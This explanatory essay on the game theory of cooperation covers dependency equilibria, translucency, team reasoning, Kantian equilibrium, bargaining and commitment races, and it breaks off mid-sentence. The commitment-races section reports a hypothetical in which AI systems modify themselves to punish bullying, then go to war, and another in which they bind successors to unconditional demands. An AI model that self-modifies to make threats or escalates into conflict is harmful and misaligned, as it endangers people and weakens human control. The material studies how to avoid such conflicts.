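The result depends on how the players' rare defections are correlated. In the table above, Row almost never defects, but when Row does, Column nearly always does too, because ε is much larger than ε². If each player instead defects by mistake with probability ε, independently of the other, Column still cooperates with probability 1 − ε when Row defects. D is then worth almost 3, so this sequence doesn't support (C, C). In general, if *c* is the limit of Column's probability of cooperating given that Row defects, D is worth 1 + 2*c* in the limit, so cooperating is at least as good when *c* is at most 1/2.

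Spohn's definition requires only that some suitable sequence exists. Proving that (C, C) is a dependency equilibrium therefore shows that the players could have beliefs that support it, but not whether they should have those beliefs about a defection that never happens.

Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium. If both players intend to defect and slip independently, Column almost always defects whichever move Row makes. As slips become rarer, the value of C approaches 0 and the value of D approaches 1. Spohn observes that every Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is a dependency equilibrium. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) mentions a stricter definition for cases with zero probabilities, under which this is no longer true. *Dependency equilibria* (2024), which studies these cases mathematically, gives a condition under which the result holds again.

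Other dependency equilibria lie between (C, C) and (D, D). For any *x* from 0 to 1, there is one in which each player cooperates with probability *x* and gets 1 + *x* on average. At *x* = 1/2, for example, CC and DD each have probability 3/8, and CD and DC each have probability 1/8. Column cooperates with probability 3/4 if Row cooperates and 1/4 if Row defects, so both actions are worth 1.5 to Row. In a second family of equilibria, the players' payoffs are unequal but always add up to 3. At the extremes, one player gets 2 and the other gets 1.

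So dependency equilibrium allows mutual cooperation without selecting it. In most games, too, the concept doesn't select a single outcome. According to *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025), a typical game has only isolated Nash equilibria, while its dependency equilibria fill a space with many dimensions. Spohn finds the dependency equilibria that can't be improved for both players most attractive, and in this table only (C, C) qualifies. But this selects (C, C) by an added rule about what is good for the group, not by the conditional probabilities.

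Spohn also proves that any cell at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. The proof mixes the better cell with a small share of the Nash equilibrium. A player who takes their part in the better cell expects the other to do the same. A player who does anything else expects the other to play the Nash equilibrium, and so can expect at most the equilibrium payoff. The probabilities in the example above follow this pattern, with (D, D) as the Nash equilibrium and a tiny probability ε² in each of the two remaining cells so that every conditional probability is defined.

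*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) extends this theorem to games in which players have private information. It also proves that if the players' actions are independent, a dependency equilibrium is the ordinary kind of equilibrium for such games. The extra outcomes therefore all come from dependence between the actions.

Spohn admits that this dependence looks like "causal nonsense", because Row's move can't both cause Column's and be caused by it. He answers that two events can be correlated because they share a cause, as the philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued. A player's action comes from their decision situation, meaning their beliefs, desires and intentions at the time. If something had shaped both players' decision situations, their actions would be correlated without either affecting the other.

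This explains how the correlation could arise, but followers of CDT and FDT would still defect, as they do when a shared background gives both players the same leaning. Spohn says the players are free to break their "entanglement" and defect, or to maintain it and cooperate. But if Row could break it alone, without Column noticing, Column would still cooperate and Row would get 3.

Spohn answers this with models that include the player's own decision situation among the causes. He thinks that, from a causal point of view, such models can justify cooperation and even taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. He only sketches this defence in the 2007 paper. Without it, he acknowledges, his proposal is open to an objection that economists made to an old theory of two competing firms, in which each firm assumed that its rival would respond to its own decision. The economists argued that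 this assumption makes no sense when both firms decide once and at the same time, and they reinterpreted the theory as one about decisions over many periods.

Another way to support the dependence is to change how the players model themselves. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies agents that treat themselves as part of the environment they are trying to predict. It proves that every dependency equilibrium matches an equilibrium among such agents if they also have a correlation device like Aumann's. This gives dependency equilibrium a clearer setting, but someone who objects to Row treating its own action as evidence about Column will object to these agents for the same reason.

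### Translucent players

A more ordinary reason to expect the moves to be linked is that people reveal what they plan to do. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) imagine two firms that must each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward, and being sued brings a large penalty. Each firm discusses its decision privately with its board, but the decision might leak, and the other firm could then change its own. Halpern and Pass call such players translucent. Standard game theory treats players as opaque, which means that if one changes strategy, the others keep theirs.

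The calculation is short. Suppose Row intends to cooperate and expects Column to cooperate. If Row switches to D, Column detects the switch with probability *t* and answers with D. Otherwise Column still cooperates. Switching is then worth

3(1 − *t*) + *t* = 3 − 2*t*,

and cooperating is worth 2. Cooperating is at least as good when *t* is 1/2 or more. At *t* = 0.6, switching is worth 1.8, and at *t* = 0.4 it is worth 2.2.

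Row may not be sure that Column intends to cooperate in the first place. Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, include this uncertainty. They describe cooperation as paying a cost *c* to give the other player a benefit *b*. If Row thinks that Column will cooperate with probability β and would detect a switch with probability α, cooperating is rational when

αβ*b* ≥ *c*.

In the table used here, defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2, so *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and αβ must be at least 1/2. If Row is 80% confident that Column intends to cooperate, the chance of detection must be at least 62.5%. If Row is less than 50% confident, even certain detection isn't enough, because Row's expected loss from being detected is smaller than the gain from defecting.

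Row's belief is correct only if Column can notice a change in Row's intention and still have time to respond. If Row can switch without being noticed, *t* is 0 and defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating, as usual. Row may also be able to lower *t* by looking ready to cooperate until the last second, which gives Column little chance to react. Translucency therefore works best when people are bad at hiding their intentions or have to decide early and in front of others, as a firm with a large board might.

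Taylor's objection to metagames applies here too, because Column can respond to Row's change of plan. Halpern and Pass considered describing the leaks as moves in a larger game, but each firm's response could leak and provoke another, without end, and it becomes unclear what "intending" an action means if a player might revise it at any point. They instead give each player a belief about which moves the players would settle on after a switch. Unlike the players in Nigel Howard's metagame, theirs don't have to state a rule for responding to the other player. This keeps the model simple, but it doesn't explain how two players who can each detect the other's switches would arrive at a final pair of moves.

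Translucency, like dependency equilibrium, allows (C, C) without selecting it. If a player may believe anything about the other's response, Halpern and Pass count an action as irrational only when its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some other action. Cooperating may be rational because C can bring 2 and D as little as 1, and defecting may be rational because D can bring 3 and C as little as 0. Their equilibrium concept also requires each player to get at least what they could guarantee, which leaves both (C, C) and (D, D). The conference version, *Translucent Players* (2016), points out that (C, D) is not an equilibrium, because a lone cooperator gets 0 and could have guaranteed 1.

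Capraro and Halpern use translucency mainly to explain how people behave in experiments. The formula predicts more cooperation when the benefit is large compared with the cost, and experimenters have found this pattern. In one experiment where the benefit was ten times the cost, αβ needed to be only 0.1, and nearly 80% of participants cooperated.

The idea also fits a puzzling result from the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. About 90% of their participants defected when they knew the other player's move, but only 63% did when they didn't. Players who know the other's move can't change it by letting their intentions show, while those who don't know it may feel that their choice could still make a difference.

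But most of these experiments were anonymous and took place over computers, so participants couldn't see guilt in each other's faces. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people form beliefs in everyday life, where others often notice a change of mind, and carry them into the laboratory, where they are "arguably inappropriate". So the theory may explain why a participant cooperates while implying that the participant has made a mistake. No one had measured how likely people think they are to be detected, and Capraro and Halpern call this an important next step.

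They also found that one rival theory predicts all the same patterns in the games they studied. In that theory, by the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, people care about their own payoff, the total payoff, and the payoff of whoever ends up worst off. Someone who cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma may therefore be afraid of being caught defecting, or may want a better result for both players.

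## Picking the joint outcome that is best for the group

Dependency equilibrium and translucency both allow mutual cooperation, but they also allow mutual defection, so the players need some further reason to expect one cell rather than the other. An obvious reason is that mutual cooperation is better for both of them. Standard game theory has no place for that reason, even in a game where neither player could gain by double-crossing the other. In the game called Hi-Lo, two players each choose High or Low without communicating:

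| | Column plays High | Column plays Low |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Most people find this game easy. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) describes an experiment in which Nicholas Bardsley gave 56 Dutch students two games of this kind. In one, High paid ten times as much as Low, and in the other it paid only a ninth more. In each game, 54 of the students chose High.

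### Why best replies don't lead to High

Each player does best by matching the other's choice, so both matching cells are Nash equilibria. If Row thinks Column will choose High with probability *h*, High is worth 2*h* to Row and Low is worth 1 − *h*. Row should therefore choose High when *h* is above 1/3.

But Row has no way to work out *h*. A rational Column will choose High if Column thinks Row is likely enough to do the same. Whether Column thinks so depends on what Column thinks Row expects, and so on without end. If both players expect High, it is rational for both to choose it, but the same is true of Low.

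Gold and Sugden point out that less perfect reasoners can easily choose High. If Row assumes that Column picks at random, High is worth 1 and Low is worth 0.5. But Gold and Sugden find it unsatisfactory to explain such a simple choice by imperfect reasoning.

### Asking what "we" should do

Gold and Sugden trace the problem to the question that each player asks, "What should I do?" The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach, among others, developed a theory in which players can ask "What should we do?" instead. A player who uses this team reasoning goes through three steps:

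1. Row thinks of the two players as a single agent with a single aim. Gold and Sugden call this identifying with the group.
2. Row finds the joint profile that best serves the aim.
3. Row plays Row's own part in that profile.

In the simplest version, it is common knowledge that both players identify with the group, that they have the same aim, and that one profile serves it best. If the aim is the highest average payoff, the best profile in Hi-Lo is (High, High), so each player chooses High. Row doesn't need to predict Column's move to reach this conclusion, which avoids the endless chain of expectations.

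In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the average payoff is 2 if both players cooperate, 1.5 if only one does, and 1 if both defect, so two team reasoners cooperate. The simple version of team reasoning doesn't determine a choice when two profiles tie for best, as in Wei Dai's game, where the copies have to give different answers.

The assumption that both players identify with the group is strong, especially in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Bacharach thought that people see a game as "I" or as "we" without choosing to, much as they see a well-known drawing as either a duck or a rabbit. He expected people to think as "we" more often when some equilibrium is worse for everyone than another possible outcome, and less often when a player could gain by double-crossing the other. Hi-Lo has only the first of these features, while the Prisoner's Dilemma has both.

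This would explain why players disagree about the dilemma. According to a 1995 review that Gold and Sugden cite, 40% to 50% of participants typically cooperate when they play once, anonymously and for money.

### When only some players reason as a team

Suppose each player independently reasons as a team member with probability ω and otherwise defects. A team reasoner has to find the best instructions for whichever players turn out to be team reasoners. Gold and Sugden show how to compare the possibilities, and with the payoffs used here the average payoffs are:

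- If team reasoners in both roles cooperate, 2ω² + 1.5 × 2ω(1 − ω) + (1 − ω)² = 1 + ω.
- If team reasoners cooperate in only one role, 1.5ω + (1 − ω) = 1 + ω/2.
- If team reasoners defect in both roles, 1.

For any ω above zero, the best instruction is therefore to cooperate. A player who cooperates gives up 1 and raises the other player's payoff by 2, which increases the average payoff whatever the other player does.

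A team reasoner gets a lower average payoff than a defector. The other player cooperates with probability ω, so the team reasoner averages 2ω and the defector averages 1 + 2ω.

| ω | Average over all players | Team reasoner's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

A team reasoner does better than under mutual defection only when ω is above 1/2. At ω = 0.2, team reasoners get 0.4 each, compared with 1 if everyone defected. The defectors gain more in total than the team reasoners lose, so the average payoff still rises.

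Team reasoning therefore does not protect Row from exploitation. Even if Row knew that Column would defect, Row would cooperate, because 0 for Row and 3 for Column averages more than 1 each. Gold and Sugden accept that their rules have this consequence whenever the group does better with one cooperator than with none. If Column reasons as an individual, Column has no reason to stop defecting.

With other payoffs, team reasoners cooperate only if there are enough of them. In one of Gold and Sugden's examples, each player gets 8 for mutual cooperation and 6 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A lone cooperator now lowers the average payoff from 6 to 5, so the best instruction is to cooperate only when ω is at least 1/2. But a team reasoner who cooperates gets 8ω on average, which is more than the 6 from mutual defection only when ω is above 3/4.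 When ω is between 1/2 and 3/4, team reasoners still sacrifice some of their own payoff for the defectors.

Sugden's version adds a condition to prevent this. Players act on team reasoning only if they have reason to believe that the other players identify with the group and reason the same way. Gold and Sugden compare this to an international treaty that takes effect once enough countries have ratified it. Each country commits in advance but doesn't have to act until enough others have joined.

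This condition protects Row as long as Row's evidence about Column is good. Row might get that evidence from a public promise, or from a long record of people helping one another in similar situations. Without such evidence, two people who both accept Sugden's version will defect against each other, as two of Gauthier's constrained maximisers may. The condition therefore makes it harder for strangers to start cooperating.

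### What each player would want everyone to do

John Roemer of Yale University reaches mutual cooperation without giving the players a group aim. Roemer (2017), in *A theory of cooperation with an application to market socialism*, has each player ask which strategy they would like both players to follow. Row answers by considering only Row's own payoff. If both players follow the same strategy *E*, Row's payoff is *V*(*E*, *E*), and the strategy that makes this highest is what Roemer calls a simple Kantian equilibrium:

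*E*\* = argmax<sub>*E*</sub> *V*(*E*, *E*).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row would get 2 if both players cooperated and 1 if both defected, so Row cooperates. The answer is the same if players can randomise. If both cooperate with probability *p*, Row's expected payoff is

2*p*² + 3*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + *p*,

which is highest when *p* is 1. In Hi-Lo, the same question leads both players to High.

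In some Prisoner's Dilemmas, the group does best when both players sometimes defect. If a lone defector got 5 instead of 3, the expected payoff would be 1 + 3*p* − 2*p*². This is highest when each player cooperates three quarters of the time, for an average of 2.125 each. Each would give up some mutual cooperation for an equal chance of being the lone defector.

Roemer proves that a simple Kantian equilibrium is efficient in symmetric games where each player always gains, or always loses, when another player does more of something. Efficient means that no other combination of strategies is better for one player without being worse for another. For example, when several people fish in the same lake, each catches less if the others fish more. Suppose some unequal combination of fishing levels were at least as good for everyone as the Kantian level. Whoever fished least would do even better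 if the others cut back to that person's level. That person would then prefer this shared level to the Kantian one, but this is impossible because the Kantian level is by definition the best shared level.

The calculation resembles Hofstadter's superrationality, but Roemer doesn't claim that ideal reasoners must think alike. He says that players need to trust one another and that trust comes from experience or social convention. He regards the Nash equilibrium as the rational solution in a truly one-shot game. His theory therefore explains why people with a shared history cooperate, but doesn't show that two strangers should.

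Roemer also allows for people who ask the Kantian question only when enough others do. Someone might recycle, for example, after learning that a certain share of the neighbourhood does. If workers on strike think this way, even a few who cross the picket line can make the strike collapse.

*Evolutionary Stability of Kantian Optimization* finds that Kantian players have an advantage over players who choose best replies if the Kantians can identify their opponents, and that natural selection otherwise favours the players who choose best replies. If nobody can recognise anyone, Kantians do as badly against defectors as team reasoners do. Kantians who can recognise one another and defect against everyone else are like Gauthier's constrained maximisers when the latter make no mistakes, and they do better than defectors.

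Grillo (2026) proposes a framework whose outcome is always better for the players than the Nash equilibrium, and presents this as an advantage over other theories based on what would happen if everyone did the same.

### A change of goals or a change of reasoning?

The game theorist Ken Binmore thinks that anyone who defends cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma has described the players' goals wrongly. He takes the payoffs to include everything a player cares about. If a player would prefer to defect whatever the other player did, they should defect. If they wouldn't, perhaps out of kindness or a dislike of inequality, the stated payoffs are wrong. On this view, a team reasoner is an ordinary player with unusual preferences.

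With these payoffs, a player who values both players' payoffs equally does better by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Changing what players care about, as in Schwarz's proposal, is therefore enough to produce cooperation, so this game gives no reason to think that a new kind of reasoning is needed.

Hi-Lo gives a much better reason. The players' payoffs are equal in every cell, so replacing them with their average leaves the table unchanged, and (Low, Low) is still an equilibrium. A dislike of inequality makes no difference, because the payoffs are already equal. A wish to repay kindness doesn't help either, because if both play Low, each is already doing as much for the other as possible, given the other's move.

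Gold and Sugden show that the same problem can arise in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Their example has payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0. If both players care only about their average payoff, the outcome is worth 8 to each if both cooperate, 6 if both defect and 5 if their moves differ. The game is then a version of Hi-Lo, and two players who want the best result for the group could both defect because each expects the other to.

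They therefore agree with Binmore that someone who sees the game as an individual should defect, but deny that everyone must see it that way. When Row identifies with the group, both the goal and the agent pursuing it change. Colman and Gold (2017), in *Team reasoning*, likewise say that team reasoners aim at a collective payoff and reason from preferences to decisions in a distinctive way.

Roemer makes a similar claim about Kantian players. He shows that every simple Kantian equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each player tries to maximise the total payoff, but he doubts that people who cooperate are pursuing the total. The two accounts differ in Hi-Lo, where players who maximise the total could end up at either High or Low, while Kantian players choose High.

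These replies don't explain why Row should think as a member of a team. Bacharach says that Row doesn't choose whether to think this way. Sugden thinks that people can choose, but that rationality can't settle the choice, because we can only ask what is rational for a given agent with a given goal. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that individuals should choose to be part of whichever agent best achieves their own goals.

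Hurley's answer works in Hi-Lo, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row's own goals are best served if Column reasons as a team member and Row doesn't. Bardsley also objects that anyone who wonders whether to ask "What should I do?" or "What should we do?" is already asking as an individual. Team reasoning coherently explains how members of a team can choose a joint outcome, but it gives someone who doesn't yet identify with the team no reason to join.

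### Testing team reasoning

The popularity of High in Hi-Lo doesn't show that people reason as a team, because players who assume the other picks at random also choose High. Karpus and Gold (2016), in *Team Reasoning*, review experiments designed to separate the two explanations. The usual rival to team reasoning is cognitive hierarchy theory, which sorts players into levels. Level-0 players pick at random, level-1 players choose the best reply to level-0 players, level-2 players the best reply to level-1 players, and so on.

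Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2013) showed pairs of participants a pie with three slices. Both received money if they picked the same slice and nothing if they didn't. The slices had no labels, and their positions varied between groups of participants. Two slices were always alike or mirror images of each other, so players who aimed for one of these had only an even chance of matching. The researchers expected team reasoners to choose the third slice because it was unique. The table gives the results for five of their eleven games.

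| Payoffs for matching on the two similar slices | Payoffs for matching on the unique slice | Do level-1 and level-2 players choose the unique slice? | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 10) and (10, 9) | (9, 9) | No | 74% |
| (9, 11) and (11, 9) | (10, 10) | No | 86% |
| (10, 10) and (10, 10) | (11, 11) | Yes | 96% |
| (10, 10) and (10, 10) | (9, 9) | No | 18% |
| (9, 10) and (10, 9) | (9, 8) | No | 4% |

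The first two rows are good evidence for team reasoning. Most players passed up a slice that offered them more money and chose the one on which they could expect to meet. The fourth row is evidence against it, at least in the form the researchers tested. The unique slice would have given two team reasoners a guaranteed 9, while picking one of the other two at random was worth only 5 on average, but fewer than a fifth of players chose the unique slice. That slice was the most popular choice in seven of the eleven games. Cognitive hierarchy theory could explain the results in three of those seven and in the other four.

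Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) tested games that are closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the best outcome for the group is not an equilibrium. This is one of them:

| | Column plays X | Column plays Y | Column plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays X | 8, 8 | 5, 9 | 5, 5 |
| Row plays Y | 9, 5 | 7, 7 | 5, 9 |
| Row plays Z | 5, 5 | 9, 5 | 6, 6 |

The only Nash equilibrium of the game above is (Z, Z), and team reasoners choose X. Against a random opponent, X is worth 6 on average, Y 7 and Z about 6.7, so a level-1 player chooses Y and a level-2 player replies with Z. Neither kind of reasoning explains a choice of X. In four of the five games that Colman and colleagues used, slightly more than half of the participants chose the team's action, and in the fifth 86% did. But someone who reasons as an individual, cares about the total payoff and expects the other player to choose X would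 also choose X, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the participants had different goals or a different way of reasoning.

Karpus and Gold call the evidence "at best, mixed". Every test has to assume that people will think as a team in the chosen game and that the researchers know what the team wants. If a prediction fails, either assumption could be wrong.

### What should the group aim for?

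Maximising the average payoff is a convenient aim, but it can require one player to give up everything for the other. Karpus and Gold change the Prisoner's Dilemma so that Row gets 5 for defecting alone, while Column still gets 3 for doing so. A team that maximises the average would then choose the cell where Row defects and Column cooperates, which has an average of 2.5 but gives Row 5 and Column nothing. Averaging also assumes that one unit of payoff is worth the same to both players, which standard game theory doesn't require.

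*Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) objects that the theory is too flexible if the group's aim can be anything. One can justify choosing any outcome by constructing a suitable group aim, as long as no other outcome is better for everyone. Kantian reasoning is more restrictive, since in a symmetric game it compares only the outcomes in which everyone follows the same strategy.

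Sugden would require the joint outcome to benefit every member of the team. Each player must get more than they could guarantee alone, and each must be needed to bring the outcome about. In Karpus and Gold's modified game, each player can guarantee 1 by defecting, so only (C, C) qualifies. But in Hi-Lo the players can guarantee nothing, so both (High, High) and (Low, Low) qualify, which leaves the original problem of choosing between them.

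Karpus and Mantas Radzvilas solve this by choosing the outcome with the most mutual benefit, which they measure by the smaller of the two players' gains. Their rule selects High in Hi-Lo and cooperation in both versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. It may also explain why so few people chose the unique slice worth 9 when two others were worth 10 to both players. Team reasoners who follow this rule would first discard the slice that was worse for everyone, then look for a way to choose between the other two. This explanation accounts for the results in ten of the eleven pie games, but Karpus and Gold proposed it after seeing those results, so it still needs a separate test.

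## When the players want different deals

Players who agree to avoid mutual defection may still disagree about the terms. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but would do even better if Column always cooperated and Row sometimes defected. Row could try to get this with the policy "if you are certain to cooperate, I cooperate with probability *x*, and otherwise I defect".

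Suppose Column can read this policy and Row can't go back on it. Column gets 2*x* on average by accepting and 1 by refusing, so accepting is better for Column when *x* is above 1/2. Row then gets 2*x* + 3(1 − *x*) = 3 − *x* on average.

| Row's offer (*x*) | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.51 | 2.49 | 1.02 |

Row does best by offering only slightly more than 1/2, which leaves Column with little more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. But Column can make the same kind of offer. If both insist on *x* = 0.6, each waits for the other to promise to cooperate with certainty, so both defect and get 1. By the folk theorem for programs, every split in the table can occur in equilibrium, so the players can't choose a deal by checking which ones are stable.

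Masquerade, the program that tests simple rules against its opponent, would have the same trouble if it could also test this policy. Two copies would each pick the policy that favours itself, find no proof that the other cooperates, and defect. Orthonormal admits that this can happen to any two such programs that prefer different deals, even if each would accept a worse deal against a simpler opponent.

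### Chicken and commitment races

Holding out costs more in Chicken, the game between two drivers:

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Row goes straight | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver does best to go straight if the other swerves and to swerve if the other goes straight. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria in which exactly one driver swerves, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, each driver tosses a coin to decide. They crash a quarter of the time, and each gets an average payoff of 1.5.

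If Column sees Row throw the steering wheel out of the window, Column does best by swerving, which gives Row 3. So as long as Column responds sensibly to Row, Row does better with a policy of going straight whatever Column does than with one of responding sensibly to Column.

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes what happens when both players see this advantage. He considers agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences, regardless of how the situation arose. Such an agent threatens others whenever it expects them to give in, and it gives in to credible threats itself. Reputation usually limits this, because giving in to one threat invites more. But if the stakes are high enough or reputation matters too little, whoever commits first can largely control what the other does.

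Suppose that two drivers who both wait will agree to swerve. The choice between committing and waiting then has the same payoffs as Chicken. If only one driver commits, that driver gets 3 and the other gets 1. They get 2 each if neither commits and 0 each if both do. If Row thinks that Column will commit with probability *p*, Row's expected payoff is 3(1 − *p*) from committing and 2 − *p* from waiting. Row does better by committing when *p* is below 1/2.

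Kokotajlo adds that "first" refers to how much each agent has learned about the other when it commits, rather than to clock time. An agent that works out the other's commitment before choosing its own policy swerves, so each has a reason to commit before thinking very hard. He compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, so agents have an incentive to become updateless early.

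In his example, two advanced AI systems each think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. Their definitions of bullying differ slightly. When they meet many years later, each regards the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they go to war.

One objection is that such capable agents would see this coming and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early makes them choose before they are wise enough to choose well. Another objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. He answers that a program can bind itself far more easily than a person can, by altering its code. He holds these views tentatively and isn't sure the problem is a big one.

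Making commitments conditional, so that Row goes straight unless Column has already committed to doing so, may not solve the problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains why in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Suppose Row and Column are AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, and each learns of the other's commitment only after a delay. If Row would drop its demand on discovering a clash, Column has a reason to demand a lot and let Row back down. Row foresees this and makes its demand unconditional.

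Another proposal is a compulsory delay during which players can withdraw their commitments. This gives them time to notice a conflict, but it can start a new race over who withdraws, and someone has to enforce the delay.

Players could also commit before simulating each other. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed this so that neither agent could influence the other's commitment. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thinks the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster. Committing this way protects Row from being bullied, but two drivers who both do it can still crash.

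### Refusing some of the time

A player can also discourage greedy demands without rejecting them every time. In the Ultimatum Game, for example, a proposer suggests how to divide $10, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing.

Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* explains that an EDT responder accepts even $1, because once the offer has arrived, refusing it is no longer evidence about its size. A CDT responder also accepts, since $1 is better than nothing. A proposer who knows the responder will accept therefore offers $1. Under FDT and related theories, the responder can consider that the proposer may have predicted the response before choosing the offer.

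Yudkowsky's solution appears in *Probabilistic Negotiation*. A responder who thinks an equal split is fair, and who receives an offer of $4, should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer keeps $6 if the responder accepts, so the proposer expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5. The same calculation gives a probability for any other offer:

| Offer to the responder | Accept with probability just under | Proposer expects just under | Responder expects just under |
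|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 5/6 | $5 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 5/7 | $5 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 5/8 | $5 | $1.25 |
| $1 | 5/9 | $5 | $0.56 |

A responder who offers and accepts equal splits expects $5, so a proposer who knows this policy can't gain by offering less. A proposer who honestly thinks $4 is fair still gets a deal five times out of six. If the responder always refused unequal offers, an honest disagreement would leave both players with nothing.

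Column can use this policy against Row's offer in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Column accepts an offer of *x* with probability *a*, and both players otherwise defect, Row expects 1 + *a*(2 − *x*). This is less than the 2 Row gets from mutual cooperation when *a* is below 1/(2 − *x*). At *x* = 0.6, Column should accept with a probability just under 5/7. Column then expects about 1.14 instead of the 1.2 from always accepting, but Row no longer gains by asking for more than an equal split.

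In Chicken, a driver who faces someone committed to going straight would swerve slightly less than two thirds of the time. The committed driver then averages slightly less than 2 and would have done better to agree that both swerve. But this policy leads to a crash more than a third of the time, and the driver who uses it must risk that crash even after the other has thrown away the steering wheel. An agent that refuses blackmail faces the same difficulty once it has been threatened.

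Yudkowsky developed the underlying principle in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. A player should accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. Suppose you and another player each get 8 if you fail to agree. You think 12 each is fair, but the other player thinks 11 for you and 13 for them is fair. Accepting their split would reward them for having a self-serving idea of fairness. Accepting 10 for yourself and 11 for them would still give both of you more than 8, but it wouldn't reward them, because they could have had 12 by agreeing with you.

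Another contributor to the discussion suggested giving each player what the *other* thinks that player deserves. In the example, you would get 11 and the other player would get 12, which is better for both of you than 10 and 11. The objection is that each player's idea of fairness then determines only the other's payoff, so a spiteful player could claim that you deserve very little and lose nothing by it. In Yudkowsky's version, such a claim also lowers the payoff of the player who makes it.

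*Cooperative Oracles* formalizes the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. The players don't need identical sets, but they lose less when their ideas of fairness are close. They also need to predict one another's policies, because a proposer who doesn't expect refusals has no reason to make better offers.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Yudkowsky assumes that the players already have a definition of fairness, which he calls "magical". A payoff table doesn't provide one. Multiplying all of Column's payoffs by ten leaves Column's preferences unchanged, so "an equal split" has no clear meaning unless the players share a unit such as money.

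John Nash, who also gave Nash equilibrium its name, proposed a rule in 1950 that avoids this problem. It starts from the payoffs that the players can reach together, including by lottery, and the fallback payoffs that they get if they don't agree. Let *u*<sub>R</sub> and *u*<sub>C</sub> be the players' payoffs from an agreement, and *d*<sub>R</sub> and *d*<sub>C</sub> their fallback payoffs. Among the agreements that leave neither player worse off than the fallback, the Nash bargaining solution is the one with the highest value of

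(*u*<sub>R</sub> − *d*<sub>R</sub>)(*u*<sub>C</sub> − *d*<sub>C</sub>).

If Column's payoffs are ten times larger, this product is ten times larger for every agreement, so the choice stays the same.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the natural fallback is mutual defection. The product of the players' gains over that fallback is 1 × 1 = 1 for mutual cooperation and 1.4 × 0.2 = 0.28 for the deal that gives Row 2.4 and Column 1.2. No deal has a higher product than mutual cooperation, so each player who follows the rule picks (C, C) and cooperates.

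The answer is less obvious in Karpus and Gold's modified game, where Row gets 5 for defecting alone. Under Nash's rule, Row defects one time in twelve while Column always cooperates, which gives Row 2.25 and Column about 1.83.

Nash derived this rule from several conditions, one of which says that removing options the players wouldn't have chosen should make no difference. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky dropped this condition and proposed a different rule, which gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could gain over the fallback. In the modified game, Row could gain at most 2.5 without leaving Column worse off than the fallback, and Column could gain at most 1.5 without leaving Row worse off. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each player about 53% of their maximum gain on top of the fallback, so Row gets about 2.32 and Column about 1.79.

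The payoffs under the two rules differ by less than 0.07 for either player. But if Row has committed to accept nothing below 2.32 and Column nothing below 1.83, they can't agree, and both get 1. Kokotajlo imagines this kind of clash between two AI systems that define bullying by these two rules. With randomised refusal, the players would lose much less by disagreeing. Column could accept Row's terms with a probability just under 95%, which would bring Row's expected payoff below the 2.25 that Column considers fair.

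The players must also agree about the fallback, which is easy in the Prisoner's Dilemma but hard in Chicken. If the fallback is a crash, both swerving has the highest product, 2 × 2 = 4. But *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) points out that each driver may expect the other to swerve. Each then expects 3 without an agreement, and no agreement can give 3 to both. A driver may also claim to expect 3 to bargain for more. Committing early changes the fallback, so players who plan to use Nash's rule can still have a reason to race to commit first.

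### Safe Pareto improvements

Players who can't agree on a fallback may still be able to make conflict less harmful. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes that are Pareto improvements no matter how the players would have resolved the original game.

They suppose that each player sends a representative to play. The representatives would normally play the original game Γ, with outcome Π(Γ), but the players don't know what that outcome will be and can't give it probabilities. They can instead instruct the representatives to play another game, Γ<sup>*s*</sup>, with fewer actions or different goals. Γ<sup>*s*</sup> is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

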